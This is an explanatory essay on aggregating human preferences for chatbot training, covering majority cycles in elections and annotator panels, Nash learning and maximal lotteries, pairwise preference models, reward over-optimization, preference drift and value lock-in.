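This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\log\lambda$ as the score. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) derives the same result for the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings. Liu and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their model with Plackett–Luce, but the two use the same ranking formula.

In the population that the theorem assumes, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the Bradley–Terry assumption is exactly true. The cycles come from using a small panel to represent that population. Suppose three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Most people prefer the first to the second (67%), the second to the third (67%) and the first to the third (80%). A panel of three annotators still produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but with 101 annotators the chance is well below one in a thousand.

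In the theorem, the number of answers grows while the number of annotators stays fixed, which overcomes this effect. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so more and more answers become almost equally popular, and a small panel orders these answers haphazardly. In the extreme case, all weights are equal and the population is evenly split on every pair. As Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) point out in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, an odd number of people with strict rankings, however large, can never reproduce such a tie. A reward model that could represent the resulting cycles would only be learning noise.

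Liu and colleagues also show that panels become unlikely to have a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, as the number of answers grows. The same objection applies to this result, because in the population the answer with the largest weight beats every other.

The Luce model also leaves out cultural difference, because everyone's ranking comes from the same distribution. To include it, we can give each group its own weights. Suppose each of the three groups in the career example gives its first, second and third choices weights of 16, 4 and 1. Members then depart from their group's usual ranking fairly often, but across the whole population each answer still beats the next by 55% to 45%. Recruiting more annotators would only make this cycle clearer. Cultural differences can therefore produce a real cycle, but only if the groups disagree in the right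 pattern.

### Disagreement along a shared axis

People can disagree sharply without producing a cycle. Suppose three answers to a grieving user range from secular through mixed to religious. Each annotator has a favourite point on this scale and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they rule out majority cycles.

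Nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the mixed answer last. Anyone who prefers S to M therefore has the ranking SMR and also prefers S to R. If most people prefer S to M, most also prefer S to R, which rules out the cycle in which S beats M, M beats R and R beats S. The same argument from the religious end rules out the cycle in the other direction. The result also holds for scales with more answers, since any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

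This holds even if half the annotators are devout and the other half want no mention of God. They only need to agree on which answers are more religious. Disagreement along a single cultural axis, however large, can't produce a majority cycle, but it can still cause the Borda problem in the grief example.

A second axis removes the guarantee against cycles. If three answers sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own position, one group can rank them A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. If the groups are equally large, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is Condorcet's paradox.

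Majorities can be consistent even when a population doesn't meet Black's condition exactly. In large surveys, almost every possible ranking has some supporters, including rankings that put the middle option last. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) argue in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that majorities stay consistent if people rank the middle option last less often than either option beside it. In a survey on the 2017 Dutch election, for example, roughly 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties, and fewer than 20% ranked the centrist party D66 last.

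A group's preferences don't usually form a cycle, even when it takes several dimensions to describe them. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to summarise how people rated parties or candidates in 49% of the elections they studied, and two in another 34%, but cycles were extremely rare.

### How often do majorities form cycles?

Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. After each election, survey respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings of more than 420,000 people into rankings and worked out which option a majority preferred in each pair.

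A cycle prevented there from being a Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to groups of voters under-represented in the survey. Cycles can also occur among options that lose to a Condorcet winner. Including these, five of about 8,100 sets of three options (0.06%) formed a cycle. The rate would be about 8% in a large electorate if all rankings were equally likely.

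Even when head-to-head results are close, a group's preferences rarely come near a cycle. Among the Dutch respondents in 2017, D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing the first two results would create a cycle. But people who ranked D66 above the VVD and the VVD above GroenLinks counted against both reversals, and most other rankings that supported one reversal counted against the other. Only the 50 of 938 respondents who ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66 supported both.

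Real groups can have cyclic preferences. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to choose between possible prime ministers two at a time. Drawing on earlier research, Barbaro and Kurella count only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. They also cite a 2014 review that concluded the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled, largely for lack of reliable data.

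Condorcet winners are less common in smaller votes. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. The remaining 26% of polls aren't all cycles, because a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common when few people vote.

For anyone hiring annotators, a more serious risk is that a small panel will produce a consistent but wrong ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues drew 10,000 random panels of each size from election surveys in the United States, Germany and France. They compared each panel's majority preferences over three parties or candidates with those of the full survey.

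| Survey and panel size | Panel has a cycle | Panel picks the survey's winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States 1996, 20 people | under 1% | 86% |
| United States 1996, 101 people | negligible | over 99% |
| West Germany 1976, 3 people | 2% | 46% |
| West Germany 1976, 2,000 people | almost never | 81% |
| French Communists 1988, 3 people | none in 10,000 panels | over 99% |

These cases differ mainly in how much people agreed. Three Communists were enough to represent a group that overwhelmingly preferred François Mitterrand, but even 2,000 West Germans could pick the wrong party because the country was almost evenly divided. In every survey, a panel was more likely to misrepresent the majority than to produce a cycle. A reward model trained on such a panel's choices could fit them perfectly, and the fit would not show that the panel had misrepresented the majority.

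These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. A few well-known parties compete in an election, and voters largely agree on which are left and which are right. A chatbot can give endless answers, which vary in accuracy, length, warmth and values. Cycles can therefore arise more easily, although agreement that some answers are better would prevent many of them. Each election survey also covered a single country, so the surveys show that cycles are rare within many societies, but they don't show what happens when developers pool annotators from Sweden, Egypt and the Philippines.

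### Cycles in judgements of chatbot answers

Nobody appears to have published a count of majority cycles in people's judgements of answers to the same prompt. Such a count requires at least three answers per prompt and enough people who judge every pair or rank all the answers.

Few datasets come close to having enough judgements to detect a cycle in a group's preferences. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets rarely keep several annotators' separate judgements of the same item, and PRISM has none. MultiPref has four judgements of each of its 10,461 comparisons, but four people are too few to tell whether a cycle exists in the population or arose by chance from the choice of annotators.

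Community Alignment, the Meta dataset described earlier, has at least ten people's choices for many of its prompts. However, annotators picked only their favourite of four answers without ranking the rest, and favourites alone can't show whether a group's preferences form a cycle. In Condorcet's paradox, each of the three answers is the favourite of one-third of people. The same is true if the three groups' rankings are ABC, BAC and CAB, but then a majority prefers A to each of the other answers, so there is no cycle.

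The closest human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where users submit prompts and vote between two models' answers. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that in a selection from an early set of these votes, GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner, meaning it beat every other model, but the votes as a whole didn't fit a consistent ranking of the models.

This result is about models rather than individual answers, and users give different prompts to different pairs of models. If one pair happens to get more programming questions and another gets more requests for poems, preferences among the models can form a cycle even if people's preferences over the answers to each prompt are consistent.

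Chance can also produce apparent cycles, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out. The paper therefore compares Chatbot Arena votes with votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, or about 200 per pair. With 200 votes, a 53–47 percent split could easily be chance, and reversing one pair's majority can create or remove a cycle.

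Higher rates of cycles come from studies that didn't measure people's preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models judged long answers to questions, and their choices formed cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These figures measure how often a single AI judge contradicts itself. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test for language models, but the "voters" are measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length. Speed and accuracy predictably favour different models, and this isn't evidence of whether annotators in different countries would form a cycle.

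A small study that asked people directly could find a strong cycle. If each answer beat the next by two to one, about 35 judgements per pair would be enough to distinguish the majorities from an even split. The 55–45 cycle in the example with three sets of weights would need nearly 400 per pair. Researchers would also need to choose prompts on which people's values differ in more than one way, and include answers that express those differences, because they would learn little about culture or cycles from comparing four versions of the same advice.

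## Can a model be trained without a single score?

No set of scores can represent a majority cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A network that reads two answers together can represent one because it can learn each of these preferences separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea.

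### Training against a rival

Nash learning collects people's choices the same way RLHF does but replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer $y$. These estimates don't have to fit any ranking of the answers. Developers can build the model by prompting a language model to pick the better answer and then training it further on people's choices.

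The last step becomes a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and the preference model estimates which answer people would prefer. Training looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\ \mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that people prefer an answer from model $\pi$ to one from model $\pi'$, averaged over prompts and over both models' answers. The minimum picks out $\pi$'s toughest rival, and the maximum picks the model that does best against its toughest rival. A rival can always get 50% by copying its opponent, so no model can be sure of more than that. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some model gets at least 50% against every rival. If both players use such a model, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

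Finding the toughest rival at every step would be very slow, so in the main version of the method the language model competes against a blend of the current model and the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that this reaches the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for departing from the reference model, if training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Real networks can't do this exactly. Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries with those from ordinary RLHF, so their experiments don't show which summaries people would have preferred.

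### An equilibrium with three answers

In the earlier example of a job abroad, answer A favours the user's career, B the ageing father and C friendships at home. If 30% of annotators rank the answers ABC, 30% BCA, 30% CAB and 10% CBA, then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A.

The win shares add up to 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so a reward model scores C highest, even though 60% of people prefer B to C. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference model that produces all three equally often, the model trained with RLHF produces C 75% of the time, B 20% and A 5%.

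The Nash equilibrium is to give A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. The table shows how a rival that always gives the same answer would do against this mixture.

| Rival's answer | Against A (¼ of the time) | Against B (½) | Against C (¼) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

For example, A's win rate against the equilibrium is 0.25 × 50% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 50%. A mix of answers has the average of its answers' win rates, which is also 50%, so nothing beats the equilibrium.

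In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C beats A by 40 points, while the other two margins are 20 points, so B's share is twice that of A or C. If B were rarer, a rival could win by always giving C.

These shares don't match people's first choices. C is the favourite of 40% of people but makes up 25% of the answers, while B is the favourite of 30% and makes up 50%. The mixture also gives fewer users their favourite answer than always giving C would (32.5% against 40%), and more users their least favourite (32.5% against 30%). Its advantage is protection against a rival that most people would prefer. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call this goal pessimistic and doubt that it always suits the training of language models.

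Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better and is more stable. In their example, the preferences of three types of people, each about a third of the population, form a cycle. RLHF without a penalty always gives one answer if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives a different answer if that type is slightly more common. A change of one percentage point in that type's size moves the equilibrium shares by only about one point. But this stability depends on the cycle. If there are only two answers and support for the first falls from 51% to 49%, the equilibrium switches from always giving the first to always giving the second.

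### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had found the same solution decades earlier. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984, under the name maximal lottery. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of people who prefer option $i$ to option $j$, minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. A lottery $p$, which gives each option a probability, is maximal if

$$p^{\top}Mq\ \geq\ 0\quad\text{for every other lottery } q$$

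This means that if we draw one option from $p$ and one from $q$, on average at least as many people prefer the draw from $p$ as prefer the draw from $q$. For a short list of options, linear programming can find the maximal lottery quickly.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning and some related methods lead to maximal lotteries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) specifies that the match is exact for a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for departing from the reference model. Such a penalty pulls the result towards what the reference model already tends to say.

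The match is useful because voting theorists have already worked out how maximal lotteries behave. For instance, adding near-copies of one answer doesn't change the other answers' shares. If the language model can phrase C in ten equivalent ways, the ten versions split C's quarter. Munos and colleagues add that, at least with unlimited data, a preference model's estimate for A against B doesn't depend on how often annotators saw C, whereas a reward model's ranking of A and B can.

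Maura-Rivero and colleagues also favour maximal lotteries because these always pick an answer that a majority ranks first, if there is one. RLHF can miss such an answer, as in the earlier example of the grieving user.

### When does the model mix its answers?

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two answers are tied, Nash learning without a penalty settles on the Condorcet winner when there is one and does not settle on a single answer otherwise.

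If always giving one answer is an equilibrium, no other answer beats it. Since there are no ties, it must beat all the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists, a model that sometimes gives another answer loses to a rival that always gives the winner. When an equilibrium mixes answers, it uses at least three, because a rival could beat a mixture of two by always giving the one the majority prefers.

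So Nash learning doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. In the grief example, a Nash-trained model would always give the secular answer, which 40% of annotators ranked last, whereas RLHF favoured the mixed answer, which nobody ranked last. Nash learning is therefore worse for the religious minority than RLHF, which it is meant to improve on.

A cycle doesn't guarantee a mixture either. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them by 53–47, 52–48 and 51–49. The model always gives the fourth, so 49% of people never get an answer they prefer to it. In general, the mixture can include only answers from the smallest group whose members each beat every answer outside it, and sometimes it leaves out some of those too.

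Liu and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about minority preferences. They expect Nash learning to mix answers most of the time, because a panel of annotators rarely has a Condorcet winner when there are many answers. But in their model this result depends on the panel being small, and with enough annotators a Nash-trained model would normally settle on one answer. If preferences over chatbot answers resemble those in the election surveys, which nearly always had a Condorcet winner, Nash learning will seldom mix answers.

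The theorem also counts answers as different even if only their wording differs. A model could satisfy it with three versions of the same career advice, which would not help a user who wanted to hear about her duty to her father.

### Several numbers for each answer

A preference model that processes answers in pairs needs a lot of compute. Comparing five answers with each other takes 10 passes through the network, and comparing 100 takes 4,950, whereas a reward model needs only one pass per answer. The order of the two answers in the input can also change the result. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoids both problems by processing each answer once and giving it several numbers instead of one.

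The numbers come in $k$ pairs, written $(a,b)$. The model compares answers $i$ and $j$ with the formula

$$s(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\,b_{jl}-b_{il}\,a_{jl}\big)$$

and predicts that a share $\sigma(s)$ of people prefer answer $i$. The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ depend on the prompt and can't be negative. Swapping the two answers only changes the sign of $s$, so their order doesn't matter. If there is one pair of numbers, $b$ is always 1 and the weight is 1, then $s=a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

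This can represent a cycle. If each answer's $(a,b)$ is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle and the weight is 1, then $s$ is the sine of the angle from arrow $i$ to arrow $j$, so an answer beats any other less than half a turn ahead of it. If arrows A, B and C are 120° apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a predicted share of 70%. With enough pairs of numbers, the model can reproduce any pattern of preferences among a given set of answers.

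Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of answers to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. For example, answer A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. The General Preference Model predicted the preferred answer 100% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model between 50% and 63%.

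The researchers created these circular preferences, which nobody held, by changing the question, much as a change of classroom produced the professor's apparent cycle. If the model knew which criterion applied, four ordinary scores would be enough. Zhang and colleagues also understate the Bradley–Terry model's results by comparing it to random guessing. Any ranking of three answers must get at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong, so the best possible result is 67%. The perfect result shows that a model can store a cycle, but it came after 50 passes through a few hundred examples, and the test used different pairs from the same dataset.

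The General Preference Model also did better than a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model can pick the better of two answers. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% when both were built on the small Gemma-2B-it, and 91.9% against 90.6% on the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are useful, but they aren't evidence of cyclic preferences. The test has a fixed correct choice for each separate pair, so a good enough model that gives each answer a single score could get every pair right.

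When Zhang and colleagues used the model to train a chatbot, its answers became longer. After the chatbot had three rounds of training with their own algorithm and the smaller preference model, GPT-4-turbo chose its answers over a reference model's 48.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a chatbot trained with a Bradley–Terry model. After a correction for length, its rate fell to 37.7%, below the Bradley–Terry chatbot's 42.2%.

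### Adding a ranking to the circle

Many answers are better than others for ordinary reasons, such as accuracy, and a circle is an awkward way to represent this. Suppose a fourth answer beats A, B and C. With one pair of numbers, A, B and C would all have to lie within half a turn ahead of it, but three answers that close together can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score to the circular part. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model uses

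$$s(y_i,y_j\mid x)=\underbrace{r(y_i)-r(y_j)}_{\text{ranking}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{v}_j}_{\text{circular part}}$$

where $r$ is a single score, $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of numbers from the General Preference Model, and $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix that makes the circular part change sign when the two answers swap places.

The career example divides this way. The scores are about 0.15 for C, 0 for B and −0.15 for A, and the circular part adds 0.55 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The total for A against B is −0.15 + 0.55 = 0.40, which gives 60%. The total for C against A is 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85, which gives 70%.

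Huang and colleagues prove that the General Preference Model needs at least two pairs of numbers to represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every answer in it. They also claim that the model can't represent some cycles together with such a winner, however many pairs it has. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it fixes the numbers for the answers in the cycle beforehand. With two or more pairs, other numbers would produce the same cycle and allow a winner. The hybrid model is a General Preference Model with some of its numbers held constant, so any advantage must come from being easier to train. On artificial data with a cycle and a winner, it learned faster and became more accurate.

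The gains on RewardBench 2, a harder test that mostly involves picking the best of four answers, are small.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid leads by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Removing parts of the design that should have helped sometimes raised the score by about half a point, so some of the lead may be luck. Huang and colleagues emphasize questions with several correct answers, where the hybrid's score with Llama rose from 73.53% to 74.51%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which would make the gain one question.

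The size of the circular part doesn't measure how circular people's preferences are. The two parts are fully separate only if the numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ average zero. In a trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the circular part included some of the ranking.

The researchers also used the hybrid to train chatbots over three rounds. In the first round, the ranking had double weight and the circular part had none, and the two weights then moved closer together. With a Llama preference model, the chatbot trained this way won 41.9% of comparisons after a correction for length. Equal weights throughout gave 40.6%, and starting with only the circular part gave 38.7%. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and a ranking could apparently account for most of its choices.

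### People, data and chance

None of these studies tested whether its method helps with cultural disagreement. The judges in the chatbot experiments were language models, and the cycles were artificial. A useful experiment would have people from several countries judge every pair among a few answers that reflect different values, and check whether a pairwise model predicts new people's choices better than a reward model. A preference model trained on pooled choices also has no information about who is asking. Like a reward model, it would make the same predictions for a divided population as for one in which everyone has the same mild preference.

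The General Preference Model and the hybrid can compare answers with little computation, but collecting people's choices is still expensive. Ten answers have only nine independent gaps in score, but they form 45 pairs, each with its own majority to estimate. With few annotators, some of these majorities will be wrong, and a flexible model can learn cycles that arose by chance. The trained chatbot would then vary its answers to reflect a disagreement that doesn't exist.

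The extra effort may also change little. Koriyama and Liang prove that, with a penalty, Nash learning and RLHF give nearly the same result when preferences almost fit a set of scores. They propose another method without a single score, in which the model repeatedly replaces its answer, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. When preferences almost fit a ranking, the first replacement nearly reproduces RLHF, and the second adds most of the effect of any circular preferences.

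If a real cycle exists, Nash learning gives users different advice by chance. Two people with the same ageing father and the same job offer could ask the same question, and one would hear about duty and the other about salary. A lottery can be a fair way to choose when a group has to share one outcome, such as a president. Chatbot users don't have to share an answer, and under a random draw, those who want the career advice are no more likely to get it than those who don't.

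Many applications would also distort the lottery, because they run models at a low temperature, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. The career model would then give B almost every time, though 60% of people prefer A to B. A better answer might describe all three considerations and ask the user which matters most. If most people preferred that answer to each of the others, it would be a Condorcet winner, and the model could give it every time.

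## How does a fixed reward model go out of date?

A preference model can represent cycles that a reward model can't, but both are trained on what people chose at one time from one set of answers. Two kinds of change can make them wrong. During training, the language model may start to produce answers unlike any that annotators compared (distribution shift). After release, people's preferences may change while the model keeps the behaviour it learned (preference drift).

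### New answers, old scores

Suppose annotators compared condolence letters of 100 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model may learn that longer letters are better, which is true within that range. The language model then gets a higher score for writing 300 words, and a higher one still for 600, even though nobody has judged a 600-word letter and a grieving person may well dislike it.

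OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem, called reward over-optimization, in 2020, in the summarization project described earlier. As they trained the language model to score higher and let it move further from its starting point, people at first liked its summaries more and then less.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern with a large reward model standing in for people. They trained smaller reward models on the large one's judgements, chose answers that a small one scored highly, and checked these answers with the large one. When they drew several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's rating changed roughly as

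$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the small reward model. The rating peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d=a/b$, where the divergence is four times as large. A developer who allows that much divergence loses the whole gain.

New comparisons help with this problem. If annotators now compare letters of 300 and 600 words, the reward model can learn that 600 is too many. The new data fill a gap in the old data, so they help even if nobody's taste has changed.

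New comparisons don't necessarily help with preference drift. A developer can have an AI judge compare this week's answers, but if the judge learned its standards two years ago, it will still apply those older standards. New human choices can also be outnumbered by old ones. Suppose 70% of 100,000 old choices favour answer A over B, and only 40% of 10,000 new ones do. In the combined data, A still wins 67% of the time, so the reward model ranks A higher even though most people now prefer B. Even if the data are recent at release, preferences can change afterwards.

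### What stays frozen when models change every few weeks?

As of late 2026, leading developers release new models every few weeks, so few people use the same one for years. But a new model can still reflect old preferences, because its developer may have reused comparisons, a reward model, an AI judge or a written list of principles from earlier models.

Developers seldom disclose how old their preference data are, so outsiders usually know only that the data predate the model's release. In published research, the data can be years old. Bhatia and colleagues' 2025 experiments used choices that Anthropic's annotators had made by 2022, and Sana and colleagues' 2026 experiments used ratings from late 2023. Using older data is reasonable in a controlled experiment, and companies may well use newer data, but outsiders can't check.

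### Do people's moral choices change within days?

The faster people change, the more the age of the data matters. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts: dependents, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, drinking, violent crimes, weight, expected working hours and risk of rejecting the organ.

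Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three of the five sessions. The results cover these 404. A session had 60 comparisons and lasted about 22 minutes, and sessions were 45 hours apart on average. People who finished all five took a little over eight days.

Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and the two patients in a new order each time. In one of the easier ones, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second 10, but the second was the better candidate on the other seven facts. In the hardest two, each patient was ahead on four facts.

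On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent on the comparisons with the fewest trade-offs, and less consistent when a decision was close by their own standards or when they took many facts into account.

The 6–20% isn't a rate of preference drift. It combines repeats within a session with repeats on different days, so it includes the momentary inconsistency discussed earlier. To look for lasting change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and had the models judge 10,000 random pairs of patients. Their measure of agreement between two sessions is

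$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models choose the same patient, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the result is 0.6.

Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people's standards were changing. But the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time explains very little of the difference between sessions.

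The steadiest participants also changed, relying increasingly over the sessions on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired and stopped reading the other facts. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that choices alone don't show which occurred.

People who answered less consistently were harder to predict. The researchers divided participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated questions and how well their sessions agreed. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below both medians than for the 147 above both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, though this model was less accurate for every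 group.

Some of that difference would exist without any drift, since nobody can reliably predict a person who answers the same question inconsistently. In a second test, which is more relevant to a fixed reward model, Keswani and colleagues trained on one session and measured errors in later sessions. For the least steady group, errors became more common as the number of questions since training grew. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions and just short of statistical significance for the fourth. Errors increased less for everyone else.

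A fixed model can lose accuracy for some people within about a week. But the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and a week of practice with kidney allocation may change someone's approach more than a week of ordinary life would.

### How far do values move in a decade?

In Gallup's polls, American support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. That is an average of 1.7 points a year, on a question where opinion moved unusually fast. At that pace, two-year-old preference data would understate support by three or four points. Data from a different country than the model's users could easily be further off.

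Values don't change at the same speed or in the same direction in every country. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared World Values Survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had grown further apart overall, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had moved away from the rest. An old dataset will therefore misrepresent some countries more than others.

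Part of this change happens because younger people replace older ones, not because individuals change their minds. A developer who keeps the same annotators for ten years could find that each annotator's preferences have stayed the same and still miss the change in the population.

People's survey answers can change without an equal change in what they want from a chatbot. The reward model behind Starling may be somewhat out of date, since its ranking of countries matched the older of the two Gallup polls more closely. But this is a single comparison, and the older opinions could have come from pretraining text instead of preference data.

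### Giving old choices less weight

If preferences drift, a developer can make recent choices count for more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a version of DPO that they call non-stationary. They let the score in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time and estimate its present value by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

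Here $t_i$ is the time step of choice $i$, $T$ is the present, and $r_\theta$ is the score that DPO derives from the language model's probabilities. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old choices lose influence. At $\gamma=0.95$, a choice from the latest step has a weight of 1, one made 14 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.5, and one made 99 steps earlier has a weight of 0.006. A hundred steps of data then have the same total weight as about 20 steps at full weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

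Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. They had no preference data that recorded real change over time, so they simulated it:

- **From one country to another.** They started with Americans' answers to survey questions and blended in those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians over 100 steps. The discounted version identified the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, and ordinary DPO about 55%.
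- **From one reward model to another.** One reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the discounted version was ahead by as much as 20 points.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels gradually changed from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones. The discounted version was ahead by more than 10 points.

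When the labels didn't change, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt, which in principle would let an ordinary model learn the trend, made little difference.

These changes, such as the switch from American to Japanese opinions, were much larger than anything the surveys suggest for a year or two. Developers would also have to choose $\gamma$ without knowing how fast preferences are moving. Son and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes a known limit on the total drift, and in their helpfulness and safety tests with a sudden switch, they calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch. But in a small artificial problem, any value between 0.5 and 0.9 worked about equally well in the end.

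The first simulation also shows a danger for culturally diverse data. The method can't distinguish a change in Americans' preferences from a developer's decision to start hiring Germans. Suppose a company recruits annotators in 40 countries one year and only in the United States for the next two. With monthly steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, choices from two years ago have less than a third of the weight of new ones. The method would adjust to the absence of the other 39 countries as if people's preferences had changed. A developer could avoid this by discounting within each country, as long as it keeps recruiting in all of them.

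### The lock-in argument

So far, people have changed on their own and the model has fallen behind. A fixed model might also slow the change down. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A model trained on past choices expresses past values.
2. People who use the model absorb some of those values.
3. Developers collect new preference data from people who have used the model.
4. The new data therefore partly reflect the old model, and training on them makes the old values look like what people still want.

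If this repeats, values could become harder to change with each generation of models. Researchers call the result value lock-in.

The first step is true of training data by definition, although a model can describe values it doesn't favour. Experiments support the second. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But in that study the model's influence helped people abandon a belief, so influence alone doesn't establish lock-in.

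The third step is harder to check, because it depends on whom the companies ask and how much those people use chatbots. The argument also requires the effect to grow, or at least persist, from one round to the next. If people absorb much less from the model than from everything else, the effect could fade.

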